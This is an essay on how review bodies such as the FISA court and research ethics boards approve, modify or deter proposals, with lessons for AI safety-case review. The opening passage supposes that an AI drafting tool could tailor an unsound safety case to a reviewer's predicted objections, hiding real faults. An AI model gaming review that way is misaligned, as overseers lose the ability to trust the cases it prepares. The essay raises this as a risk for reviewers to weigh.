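AI is likely to change the cost of submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose AI drafting cuts the cost of preparing one by nine-tenths, from 5 to 0.5 in the earlier example. If rejection costs the team nothing, the threshold for submitting drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and reviewers should expect many more proposals with little chance of approval. If a rejection costs 400, the threshold only drops from 81 percent to 80. Cheaper drafting therefore does the most damage where teams can fail and resubmit without consequences. The cost of the paperwork probably never deterred teams much from submitting a flagship model, since a release is worth far more. The change should matter more for smaller and more frequent decisions, such as giving an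 AI agent access to another internal system.

The formula leaves out another effect, which may be more serious. When people write safety cases, an unsound one is usually harder to write, because somebody has to find the missing evidence or explain why it is missing. An AI system might make sound and unsound cases look equally thorough. It could also study a reviewer's past decisions, predict the objections and revise the draft until it predicts none. Teams would then have something like the FISA court's preview without involving the reviewer. Some revisions would fix real faults and others would only hide them, but both kinds would raise the approval rate.

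### How to tell whether review deters anyone

Deterrence is visible in how applicants respond when review becomes stricter. At the FISA court, the best evidence of this comes from the government's response to a 2015 law. The law requires the court to appoint an outside adviser, called an *amicus curiae*, when an application raises a novel or significant legal question, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2021) describes six instances between 2017 and 2019 in which the government learned that the court was considering an adviser. Each time, the government withdrew the application or revised it to remove the novel issue. The government later reported a similarly small number of such cases for 2015 and 2016.

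This is what Clarke's model predicts, and it is hard to explain if the government thought the court would approve anything it filed. Still, there were only six instances in three years, during which the court reported about 3,900 applications. The public doesn't know what the government was asking for, or whether it tried again later. A novel request may also be lawful, and the government may just have wanted to avoid a ruling that would bind it in future. Patel and Koreh doubt that the withdrawals were a clear gain for civil liberties, because the court doesn't have to say what the law forbids when the government withdraws a request.

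Approval rates can also miss requests that applicants abandon. A Bloomberg column cited a Reuters count for 2001 to 2012, when the court's judges approved 20,909 warrants and rejected ten, while the government withdrew 26 requests before a ruling. If the withdrawals count as stops, the court stopped 36 requests. Even that total leaves out requests that the government dropped as drafts. The official statistics cover only final applications, as Walton (2013) pointed out in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. Brenner quotes him as saying that the government withheld some requests entirely, often after an indication that a judge would not approve them. Without a count of those drafts, outsiders can't tell how much the court's review deterred the government.

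Applicants deterred from one institution may also apply to another. In 2016, the FISA court denied eight of 1,485 applications in full, while state and federal judges denied two of 3,170 wiretap requests. emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017), a post on a surveillance blog, suggested that the FBI might turn to the criminal courts when a FISA order would be too hard to get. Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge, objected that magistrates don't issue wiretaps, and added that nobody keeps statistics on the warrants they do grant, deny or modify. If agencies took their weaker requests to magistrates, no published figure would show it. Applicants can also wait for a lenient reviewer within the same institution, as some police officers in Utah do with search warrants. Comparing submission dates with reviewers' schedules would help reveal this.

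Even clear proof that a reviewer deters proposals wouldn't show that the reviewer deters the right ones. Carrie Cordero, a former Justice Department lawyer, testified in *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2018) that critics before and after September 11, 2001 had accused the department of using FISA too cautiously. If officials were holding back lawful requests, the court's approval rate would have stayed as high. To find out whether the right proposals were deterred, someone has to read a sample of the abandoned ones and judge whether they were unfit.

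Klerman's study of medieval English courts shows how much cases that would normally be dropped can differ from those that go to a verdict. In the early thirteenth century, the courts let the parties to private criminal prosecutions settle. Judges later began to take jury verdicts even in settled cases, which probably surprised people for a time. During that period, juries found 37 percent of defendants guilty in the settled cases and 82 percent in the others. An AI developer could get similar information by asking auditors to assess release proposals that teams had abandoned. It could also tighten its review without warning. If rejections rose for a few months and then fell as teams dropped or improved their weaker proposals, that would be good evidence that the review was affecting what they submitted.

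## The FISA court: revised applications and undetected omissions

The FISA court's approval rate is close to 100 percent only when the count starts with final applications, after the government has revised some proposals and dropped others. Since 2015, the courts' administrators have published figures that start with the proposed version, and the judges look much stricter in those figures. But neither count shows how often the judges approve an application that leaves out something important. The best evidence on that comes from investigators who later reviewed the FBI's files.

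### From the read copy to the final filing

Walton (2013) explained in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the proposed application, or read copy, is nearly complete but lacks the signatures of the officials who must approve it by law. The court attorney who analyzes it may recommend that the judge ask for more information, shorten the surveillance, or require special reports on how the government carries it out. The judge may then be ready to approve the application without a hearing, or may first want conditions, more facts or a hearing.

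Once it learns the judge's view, the government can revise the application, ask for a hearing to contest the conditions, file without changes, or drop it. If the government files, the judge can still rewrite the proposed order or attach a supplemental one, which often imposes a reporting requirement. A judge inclined to deny the application must give written reasons. At a hearing, the judge can question the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. Court staff also speak to the government's lawyers daily by secure telephone and meet them in person as often as two or three times a week, typically when a proposal raises a special concern, such as a new use of technology.

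In July 2013, the court had just begun to keep count, and Walton could say only that in a typical week it sought more information or changed the terms in a "significant percentage" of cases. In October, he reported that 24.4 percent of matters from July to September had involved substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The count included changes to the government's information as well as to the powers it received, but excluded typographical corrections. Walton had every reason to think the three months were typical.

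The official tally for the same year, 2013, as quoted by Lin, was 34 modifications in 1,588 requests, or 2.1 percent. Walton's rate is more than eleven times as high, though it covers a wider range of changes. He didn't publish how many matters the rate was based on or describe what had changed in them.

### What the official categories count

The 2015 law made this kind of count permanent and narrowed its definitions. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sorts each application the court has dealt with into one of four categories.

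| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Granted | The court approved the government's proposed order without a substantive change |
| Modified | The proposed order changed in substance because of the court's assessment, before or after the final filing |
| Denied in part | The court approved some targets, places or forms of collection but refused others |
| Denied | The court refused a final application entirely, or the government withdrew it, or never filed it, after learning that the court would not grant it as it stood |

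A substantive change could be a new reporting requirement, a different description of the target or place, a shorter period of surveillance, or revised minimization procedures, which limit what an agency may keep and share about Americans.

"Denied" here includes withdrawals that follow a discouraging signal from the court, which makes it a much better measure of what the judges stop than the old count of formal denials. But if the government abandons a proposal after awkward questions from a court attorney and before learning what the judge thinks, the definitions seem to leave it out of both the denials and the total.

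The "granted" category also includes orders whose applications were revised after a judge objected, because the administrators count changes to the proposed order but not to the application that supports it. For example, if a judge sees too little evidence that a suspect uses a particular phone, the FBI might add a witness's account, and the judge might then sign the order exactly as the government first wrote it. The judge caught a gap in the evidence, but the administrators count the order as granted without modification.

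The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts acknowledged this in its first report, which covered June 8 to the end of 2015. It explained that the court's questions sometimes led the government to add facts in support of probable cause. Walton had counted such cases, it said, but the new law required counting only modified orders. In that period the court modified or denied 17 percent of all applications, compared with Walton's 24.4 percent. If the judges were intervening as often as in 2013, the government changed only the facts in about 7 percent of applications. This estimate is rough because the two periods are two years apart and may have included different kinds of requests.

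The missing category matters for the judges' own defense. The questions Boasberg recalled in March 2026, as Swift reported them, were all requests for facts, such as how an agency knew that a contact was not innocent. None would count as a modification unless the answers also led to a different order.

Boasberg said the court requires agencies to modify about 20 percent of applications. That fits the official figures for 2024, when judges modified 21 percent of the surveillance and search orders they ruled on. The share rose to 32 percent in 2025, according to official figures released a month after he spoke.

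### Two counts for the same year

The Justice Department (2026) gives both counts for 2025 in its annual letter to Congress. One is based on final applications for electronic surveillance. The other, from the courts' administrators, covers proposed applications for surveillance, physical searches or both.

| 2025 | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Granted without a substantive change | 242 | 157 |
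| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

The FISA court's judges approved every final surveillance application, 97 percent of them without changes, but granted only 61 percent of proposals as the government first wrote them. Both percentages cover the same judges and mostly the same applications.

The Department filed 254 final applications, including four for searches alone. That is three fewer than the number of proposals, and the administrators recorded three full denials. The three denials were therefore probably of proposals that the government never filed in final form, although this is uncertain because applications can span two calendar years.

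The government filed three requests for business records in 2025. The Department counted all three as approved by the court without changes to the orders, while the administrators counted all three as modified.

Trends in final applications and in proposals can also differ. According to the Justice Department, the court approved 313 final surveillance applications in 2023 and modified 29 of them, or 9 percent. By 2025 the share modified had fallen to 3 percent, while the share of proposals that the court changed or refused had risen from 26 to 39 percent. The drop in modified final applications doesn't necessarily mean that the judges became less strict, because objections they settle earlier are less likely to appear in the final count.

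### The figures since 2015

The table below covers applications for surveillance, searches or both. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted partial denials as modifications until its report for 2016, when it began listing them separately. The table combines the two throughout so that the rows are comparable. Percentages exclude one application from 2023 and one from 2024 that were still pending at year's end.

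| Year | Proposals | Granted as proposed | Modified or denied in part | Denied in full | Share granted as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from June 8) | 857 | 697 | 155 | 5 | 81% |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 336 | 8 | 77% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 400 | 24 | 69% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 285 | 27 | 73% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 261 | 16 | 68% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 143 | 12 | 68% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 117 | 3 | 69% |
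| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 96 | 7 | 68% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 84 | 1 | 74% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 79 | 0 | 74% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 97 | 3 | 61% |

Over the whole period, the court granted 72 percent of about 7,800 proposals as the government first wrote them, and denied 106 in full. It had denied 11 in its first 33 years, but the new definition of a denial could explain most of that difference.

The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, with 26 full denials of all kinds, compared with 21 full or partial rejections in the roughly 40 years before. These totals are not comparable, because the older one came mostly from years in which nobody counted abandoned proposals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018) cautioned that the raw numbers offered little insight by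 themselves. A comparison with 2016 is fairer because the definitions were the same. Full denials of surveillance and search requests tripled in a year, from eight to 24, while the number of proposals fell slightly. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them weaker requests.

In the letter accompanying the 2018 report, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2019) mistakenly told Congress that the court had granted 1,318 applications without modification. That was the total number of applications, and the report lists 985 as granted.

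Partial denials rose fairly steadily from 1.8 percent of proposals in 2016 to 5.8 percent in 2025. This is probably the most encouraging trend in the series for the court's defenders, since a partial denial means a judge refused something specific.

The number of proposals fell by 83 percent between 2016 and 2025. Fortune (2021) attributed the sharp drop in surveillance targets in 2020 partly to the pandemic and partly to scrutiny of the FBI after its Russia investigation. The pandemic can't explain the whole decline, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2020) had already recorded a fall of about a quarter in 2019. If the FBI had responded to the scrutiny by dropping its weakest requests, the court should have approved a larger share of the rest unchanged, unless its judges had also become more demanding. But that share stayed at 68 or 69 percent from 2019 to 2022.

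The fall from 74 to 61 percent in 2025 is too large to be chance if the judges' decisions were independent. But they may not have been. Adding one new reporting condition to several dozen similar orders would be enough to cause the fall.

Between 2017 and 2019, the government retreated six times at the prospect of an outside adviser. In its annual reports, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded the three retreats from 2017 as one modification, one full denial and one partial denial, so the same kind of retreat can appear in any of those columns. There was one more in 2020 (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2021). There were none from 2021 to 2024, although the courts made 18 appointments of advisers in those years. Perhaps the government has become more willing to argue its novel requests in front of an adviser.

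### What a modification proves

The figures don't separate one kind of modification from another, so a high modification rate is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. A judge could modify every order by adding the same reporting clause, without having to check the evidence for any of them. The clause would be a real safeguard, and so a material change, but adding it wouldn't show that the judge would notice if an application failed to link the suspect to the phone. If another judge corrected the description of an apartment and saved a stranger from surveillance, that would also count as one modification.

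Denials are more informative. In 2025, the judges refused all or part of 18 proposals, or 7 percent. That is a reasonable minimum for how often they blocked something the government had asked to do. The true figure is higher if some of the 82 modifications narrowed the surveillance.

Published opinions are better still, because a reader can see which fault the judge found. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released one from January 2025 about a still-classified surveillance technique that the FBI wanted to use (ODNI, 2025). The law requires probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each facility or place under surveillance. The court appointed an outside adviser, found that the government had not met this requirement, and refused permission.

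The Justice Department's count of final surveillance applications for 2025 doesn't show that the court refused the FBI's request for a new power. The count includes no refusals, possibly because the government submitted the application in 2024 or because the court approved other parts of it.

A month later, the court refused a government plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking under Section 702, a program for surveillance of foreigners abroad. Judges in this program review general rules, not individual targets. ODNI dates the refusal to February 20 and the approval of a counternarcotics plan to April 9, so a tally of final outcomes would include only the approval.

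*The Evolution and Jurisprudence of The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) reports that only six opinions from the court and its appeals court were public by 2012, compared with 88 by early 2021. But routine approvals come without opinions, so if the FBI supplied wrong facts in one of those cases, outsiders would have no opinion to check for the mistake.

### The Carter Page applications

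In October 2016, the FISA court allowed the FBI to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected agent of Russia. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, such orders last up to 90 days, and a renewal has to meet the same requirements as the original. The court renewed the surveillance in January, April and June 2017, so judges approved four applications that had each gone through the full procedure.

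In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, published a review of all four applications. His investigators examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. They found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application.

One omission concerned Page's relationship with another US agency. The agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved contact from 2008 to 2013 and that he had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI left this out, even though it used Page's Russian contacts as grounds for suspicion. When a Justice Department lawyer asked the FBI agent on the case whether Page had such a relationship, the agent's answer made it sound old and irrelevant.

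The renewal applications had worse problems than the first application. All the applications relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave FBI agents an account that contradicted parts of the reports, but the later applications omitted the contradictions. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email from the other agency to say that Page had not been a source. In 2020, the lawyer pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

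A careful judge could have read these applications in full without learning any of this. The notes the court keeps for the next renewal didn't help either, because they cover only problems someone at the court has noticed.

Horowitz did not decide whether the judges would have refused the applications if they had known all the facts. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents had misled the court on purpose, but he considered their explanations unsatisfactory. The Justice Department, which had submitted the applications, later conceded to the court that at least the last two applications it had approved lacked probable cause.

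These applications can't show how common the problem was. They all concerned one man, and investigators examined them so closely because of the politics around the case. Horowitz therefore began an audit of other applications.

### Auditing the FBI's supporting files

The audit used files that FBI agents were already supposed to keep. Under the Woods Procedures, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as dated April 2001, an agent must keep a supporting document for each factual statement in an application. The court doesn't normally see these files.

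Horowitz's auditors selected 29 applications for surveillance of Americans or US residents, from eight FBI field offices, covering October 2014 to September 2019. The FBI couldn't produce the original supporting file for four of them. The auditors compared the other 25 with their files, statement by statement, and reported in March 2020 that all 25 contained apparent errors or facts without adequate support. These applications averaged about 20 problems each, and one had about 65.

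The auditors did not judge which problems were material, meaning important enough to affect the court's decision. A missing document doesn't make a statement false, and a wrong date may not matter. The Justice Department and the FBI did their own review of the 29 applications and announced in August 2020 that they had found only two material errors. They said that neither error invalidated the surveillance and that all 29 applications had shown probable cause.

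If the Department was right, most of the failures were in record-keeping, and the judges had approved applications that deserved approval. This is a serious point in the court's favor, and the Carter Page case had given many people the opposite impression. But the Department was assessing its own work, and 29 is a small sample. Even if none of the 29 was unfit, up to about 10 percent of similar applications could be, by the rule of three. The auditors also chose the sample by judgment rather than at random, so it may not represent the rest.

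A more basic limitation was that the Woods review checked only the statements that were in an application. It could expose a statement that had no supporting document, but not a fact that the agent had left out, so an application could pass perfectly and still mislead the court. The most serious faults in the Page applications were omissions of this kind.

A fuller audit in September 2021 found more than 400 instances in which the FBI had not followed the Woods Procedures in the same 29 applications. It also found that supporting files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had authorized between January 2015 and March 2020. That is under 3 percent, so most agents had kept a file, but a complete file does not guarantee that the application is accurate.

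### What the court and the FBI changed

On December 17, 2019, days after the Page report, the court publicly ordered the government to explain how it would ensure that FBI applications were accurate. The FBI promised more than 40 corrective steps, including new forms and training. In March 2020, Boasberg, by then the presiding judge, barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from drafting applications for the court. He also required the FBI to swear in each application that it had told the Justice Department's lawyers about any information that might reasonably cast doubt on the case.

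The sworn statement is aimed at omissions, so it is more relevant to the Page case than another check of the Woods file would be. It should also make agents more careful, since a false oath can end a career. But the court still has to trust the person who swears it. The Justice Department's lawyers also began completeness reviews, in which they search an FBI case file for important facts missing from the application. These reviews go further because the lawyers read material that the agent did not select for the court.

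In 2024, Congress required the court to appoint outside advisers when it reviews Section 702 plans, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. This should strengthen debate before the court over general rules, but the requirement doesn't apply to an ordinary application about one suspect.

The court's annual figures count changes to orders, so they can't show whether these reforms have made omissions rarer. Repeating the audit would help only if the auditors searched whole case files for missing facts, which takes much longer than checking the statements an agent made.

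### What a judge can find in the applicant's evidence

In the January 2025 case, the judge could see from the application that the FBI hadn't connected each facility to a foreign power, as it was required to. Judges who hear only one side can find many faults that are visible in an application, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence or a request that goes further than the suspicion behind it. The modifications and partial denials suggest that FISA judges often find them.

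But a judge cannot detect an omission that leaves no sign in the application. Suppose the FBI leaves out one suspect's innocent explanation, and another suspect has none. If the two applications are otherwise the same, the judge has no basis for treating them differently. The judge will therefore stop the same share of these unsound applications as of sound ones. In the earlier notation, *s* equals *f* for this kind of fault.

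In 2025, the judges refused all or part of 7 percent of proposals. Even if every one of those refusals had been a mistake, the judges would have stopped only about 7 percent of the applications with a perfectly hidden omission. Since most of the refusals were presumably justified, the real share would be lower. Reading more slowly wouldn't raise it, and stricter judges would raise it only by also refusing more sound applications. The same limit applies to an AI company's executives if they see only the test results the release team chose to show them.

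Most omissions leave some sign. A judge might notice that an application contains oddly little about how a source knows something, or that an earlier claim is missing from a renewal, and can then ask about it. But asking helps only if the applicant answers accurately. The Justice Department lawyer who asked about Page's relationship with the other agency asked the right question but received an inaccurate answer.

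A lawyer opposing the government in court could still miss facts that the FBI left out. An outside lawyer could have attacked the weak inferences in the Page applications and might have pressed for more about Steele's sources. But a lawyer who saw only the FBI's application could not have known about Page's work with the other agency. Page knew about it and could have told the judge in an open proceeding, but the target of secret surveillance can't learn about the application.

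The court's remaining option is to get some of its evidence from other sources. Its own staff could read the full case file behind a few randomly chosen applications each month before the judge rules. It could also question other agencies directly. In Page's case, the other agency had described the relationship in a memo to the FBI two months before the first application, so a direct question from the court would probably have revealed it.

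## Research ethics boards: few refusals, many required changes

Institutional review boards rarely refuse a study, but most of them ask for changes to a large share of the studies they see. They do this through formal decisions, whereas a FISA court judge can tell the government informally what would make an application acceptable. The boards' records therefore show more of what happens between submission and approval, though it is harder to tell whether the changes protect anyone.

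### Why boards rarely refuse a study outright

Penn IRB's *IRB Determination Guidance* lists four decisions the board can make on a new study at the University of Pennsylvania. The board can approve the study as submitted. It can withhold approval until the researchers make specific changes, such as dropping a placebo group or adding known side effects to the consent form, and one experienced member can then check the revised version without another full meeting. It tables a study when it needs more information, such as further animal data on a drug, to decide whether the study meets the legal criteria, and it discusses the researchers' answers at a later meeting. It disapproves a study only if the study fails the criteria and the board can't suggest changes that might fix it.

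Researchers can usually make a study acceptable by dropping the riskiest procedure or monitoring participants more closely, so even a very demanding board would refuse few studies. Research ethics committees in the UK have similar options. They can give a favorable opinion (with or without conditions), an unfavorable opinion, or a provisional opinion while they wait for more information or changes.

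Staff also stop some studies before the board sees them. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that, of 377 proposals between 2013 and 2015, a preparatory team stopped 13 because of flaws it considered insurmountable, and the board later rejected 19 others. Counting only the board's rejections therefore misses about two-fifths of the refusals.

### What boards decide

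The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes the early American research. In 1969, Barber and colleagues interviewed one person at each of 300 biomedical boards and found that 34 percent of the boards had never changed or rejected a project. A few years later, boards seemed much more active. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum surveyed more than 2,000 researchers and 800 board members about projects reviewed by boards at 61 institutions between July 1974 and June 1975. The boards approved 44 percent of the projects as submitted, and made changes to or requested more information on another 50 percent. Boards also differed a lot, with 14 percent changing every study and 22 percent changing no more than a third.

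In 1998, James Bell and colleagues completed a larger federal evaluation, covering 491 boards that had each reviewed more than ten new studies in a year. They asked chairs, members, administrators and researchers about approvals, concerns, required changes and how long reviews took. Their findings are hard to assess because the federal office that sponsored the work never paid for the second volume, which was to contain the questionnaires and technical details.

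More recent figures come mostly from individual committees. The table below compares the survey by Gray and colleagues with Chlebowski's 1984 study of one hospital's board, the Israeli figures, and three other reports: *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research*, *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* and *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria*.

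| Reviewers | Period | Sample | Approved as submitted | Comments, questions or changes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards at 61 US institutions | 1974–75 | National survey | 44% | 50% |
| One US teaching hospital | 12 months, published 1984 | 168 new studies | 28% | 72% |
| 25 French committees | 1994 | 976 approved studies | 31% | 69% |
| Israeli military board | 2013–15 | 302 approved studies | 56% | 44% |
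| Kyrgyz committee | 2018–22 | 138 applications | 55% | 45% |
| Austrian university committee | 2018–23 | 450 votes | 2% | 68% |

The share of studies approved as submitted runs from 2 percent to 56 percent. The quality of study design surely doesn't differ that much between Austrian researchers and Israeli military doctors, so much of the gap probably comes from the committees' habits, such as whether they withhold approval over a missing document. A low first-pass approval rate is therefore weak evidence of careful review unless one also knows what the committee asked for.

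Outright rejections are rare almost everywhere. The American hospital board and the Kyrgyz committee rejected nothing. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a committee at a Thai faculty of tropical medicine turned down 2 percent of clinical studies and 1 percent of other studies between 2010 and 2013, although it asked for revisions to nearly everything it approved. *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations* reports that the same committee refused six of 291 initial submissions. But the board in *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* did not approve 56 of the 215 proposals it decided over five years, or 26 percent.

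Rejection counts also understate how many studies fail to gain approval. In France, researchers withdrew 48 proposals before approval, three times as many as the committees rejected. Chlebowski's board deferred 13 studies, and researchers dropped four of them. The Austrian committee turned back 53 applications on formal grounds, and researchers never resubmitted some of them, for reasons that nobody recorded. Some of these researchers may have given up because the committee had found a real danger, while others may have lost their funding.

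Experienced applicants may also have an easier time, as they seem to at the FISA court. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* covers studies at Northwestern University that closed in 2010 and 2011 without enrolling anyone. In this group, the full board had deferred 10 of the 54 industry-funded studies it reviewed, but 8 of the 14 without a sponsor. This fits the idea that companies have learned what boards want. But the numbers are small, and studies that enrolled no one are an unusual group to generalize from.

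### Do the required changes matter?

In consent forms, material changes are hard to tell from mere rewording, because the wording itself protects participants. An edit might add a missing risk of death, which changes what people are agreeing to, or it might only replace "utilize" with "use".

The first kind of change would have mattered in a trial that ran at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009. Researchers kept premature infants at either a lower or a higher level of oxygen to see which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. Infants in the lower group had less eye disease, but significantly more of them died. According to *Institutional Review Boards*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded in 2013 that the board at the lead site, the University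 of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks. One was a possible higher risk of death in the lower-oxygen group. The office then put its enforcement action on hold while it worked out guidance on which risks count as reasonably foreseeable.

Critics say the boards make minor changes to wording and miss the risks. The best evidence for this comes from a survey by Gray and colleagues. Consent forms and procedures accounted for the largest share of the changes, so they compared the original forms with the revised ones. They found no significant difference in average readability or completeness. But the result is fifty years old, and an average could hide a few important corrections. If a board added a warning about a serious risk to one form, the average score would barely change, even if the warning led several people to decline to take part.

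Newer studies suggest that boards comment on more than consent forms. The Thai committee commented on research methods in over 90 percent of clinical studies and on sample size in about half. In Kyrgyzstan, 46 percent of the recommendations concerned how researchers collected, stored and protected data, and the rest were evenly split between study design and participants' rights and protection. The Israeli board required 190 revisions to 134 studies. A third were extra precautions for soldiers, who may find it hard to refuse a superior, and these were clearly substantive changes. For the Thai and Kyrgyz committees, the published categories show the subject of each comment but not how much changed as a result. A comment on sample size might lead researchers to halve the number of people exposed to a dangerous drug, or just to add a missing calculation.

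Defenders of the boards argue that review improves studies and deters bad ones. Of the biomedical researchers whom Gray and colleagues surveyed, 69 percent said that review had improved the quality of research at their institution at least to some extent, as did 78 percent of biomedical board members. At least 96 percent of every group agreed that it had protected participants. People who work within a system may overrate it, but the researchers had less reason to do so than the board members. But respondents tended to think less of boards that often asked for information or changes, so a good opinion of a board may only reflect its leniency.

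As at the FISA court, the expectation of review may deter applicants from proposing some things, and this effect is just as hard to see in outcome figures. For example, a researcher who expects questions about a placebo group may leave it out from the start.

*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes the same argument about committees that review animal experiments. Some writers take high approval rates as proof that these committees don't work well, while others reply that there is no standard for how many proposals a committee should reject. In Sweden between 1989 and 2000, committees approved about 18 percent of applications only after modifications. Most of the modifications were refinements, which are material changes because they make the methods less painful or stressful.

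Reading the studies that boards have approved can show what they miss. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, did this for 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two reviewers read the documents for each study and rated its ethical problems from 1 to 5. They gave 14 percent of the studies a 4 or 5, and all of those involved more than minimal risk. Some consent forms, for example, suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely. If the ratings are right, about one approved study in seven raised serious ethical concerns, though not all of these were necessarily unfit for approval under the rules. Two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, so the figure may not hold for research in general.

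### The same study before different boards

Boards are easier to compare when they review the same study, because differences between applicants can't explain the results. In a study published in 1982, Goldman and Katz asked 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges to review the same three protocols, or detailed study plans, and 22 agreed. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of the boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but they didn't consistently identify the same deficiencies.

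This is much better evidence than an approval rate, since Goldman and Katz knew what was wrong with each protocol. It supports the critics' view that boards notice problems with consent forms more reliably than problems with the research itself. The chair of one participating board objected that boards aren't responsible for judging scientific design. If so, the boards that approved the flawed designs were applying a narrower standard and may not have missed anything. But American boards have to weigh a study's risks to participants against the knowledge it may produce, and a badly designed study is unlikely to produce much. It's hard to see how boards could weigh the two while ignoring the design.

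Boards also disagree about studies without planted flaws. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, tracked how the boards of 14 institutions reviewed the same project on improving health care. Twelve boards used a faster procedure called expedited review, while two discussed the project at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 required documented consent. The scrutiny a study receives therefore depends partly on where the researchers submit it, but these differences don't show that any board was careless, because the rules leave room for interpretation.

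### The undercover test of 2009

Researchers without a university or hospital board can often choose which board to use. Independent boards charge for their reviews and compete for customers, so Congress worried that researchers might shop around for a lenient one. GAO tested the system with an invented product in 2008 and published the results in March 2009. Kutz (2009) described the test to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

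GAO's investigators, who had no medical expertise, invented a gel called Adhesiabloc that was supposed to help women heal after abdominal surgery. Under their protocol, somebody other than the surgeon would pour a liter of it into the patient's abdomen and leave it there. The protocol didn't explain what made up 97.5 percent of the gel, and it mentioned animal tests without giving any results. The investigators also invented a company with a mailbox but no office, forged a medical license for the lead researcher, and falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel for sale. They sent the protocol to three independent boards.

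Two of the boards objected to the protocol. The manager of one asked for the results of the animal tests and worried that the gel could cause infections. The manager later called the protocol "awful" and a "piece of junk". The other board asked where the surgery would take place and requested the diagram on which the researcher would record the incisions. One member called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and reported that the board had voted unanimously to reject it. GAO's investigators didn't have the expertise to answer the questions, so they withdrew the protocol from both boards.

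The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked only for minor edits. It wanted a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, and the investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet. Coast's seven members then approved the study unanimously. According to the minutes, they considered the gel "probably very safe". They never asked for the animal results, and they took the false claim of FDA clearance as evidence that they didn't need to assess the risks further.

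The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009), the transcript of the hearing, records that Coast's chair told congressional investigators she had voted for the study without reading the full protocol, relying on the doctor who had reviewed it for the board. One of Coast's doctors had asked whether the FDA had really approved the substance. Nobody followed this up, and the doctor wrote in an email that a lack of FDA approval "won't affect my recommendation", an unusually plain statement that a reviewer would have approved a worse version of a proposal.

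Most of this would not have shown up in ordinary outcome statistics. Coast required a change before it gave final approval, so the fake study would count as *approved after modifications*, a category that makes boards look careful. The manager who disliked the protocol never sent it to her board, so her refusal wouldn't appear among the board's votes. The unanimous rejection might be listed as a withdrawal in a tally of final outcomes. Anyone who compared the three boards by their published outcomes might have concluded that Coast was the most thorough.

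None of the three boards questioned the forged license, even though it was dated 1990 and Virginia requires doctors to renew their licenses every two years. The two boards that caught an obviously dangerous protocol still missed this visible fault in the paperwork.

### Coast's voting record and its defense

At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey said that Coast had given the committee its votes from the previous five years. They covered 356 protocols, all of which Coast had approved. Only one of its members' 2,492 votes was against approval.

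Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, disputed this under oath. He said Coast had approved more studies than that and thought Markey might be looking at figures from its audits. He didn't give a different number, but promised to send the committee a complete list. He had testified earlier that he understood Coast had declined some protocols, though he didn't know how many. He also said Coast had audited 50 to 60 studies in three years and had overturned some of its original approvals. The claim that Coast approved everything therefore comes from a member of Congress's reading of Coast's own documents.

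Dueber's main defense was that Coast was the victim of a sophisticated and illegal fraud. He argued that it had followed FDA regulations, which didn't require it to check doctors' licenses or FDA clearances, and that nobody had ever sent it a fraudulent study before. This is a fair answer to the charge that Coast should have spotted the forgeries, since the other boards didn't question them either, but it doesn't explain why Coast approved the study without seeing the animal results or knowing what was in the liquid. Checking wouldn't have taken long either. After a letter from the committee made Coast suspicious, a team there established in three to four hours that the company and the license were fake.

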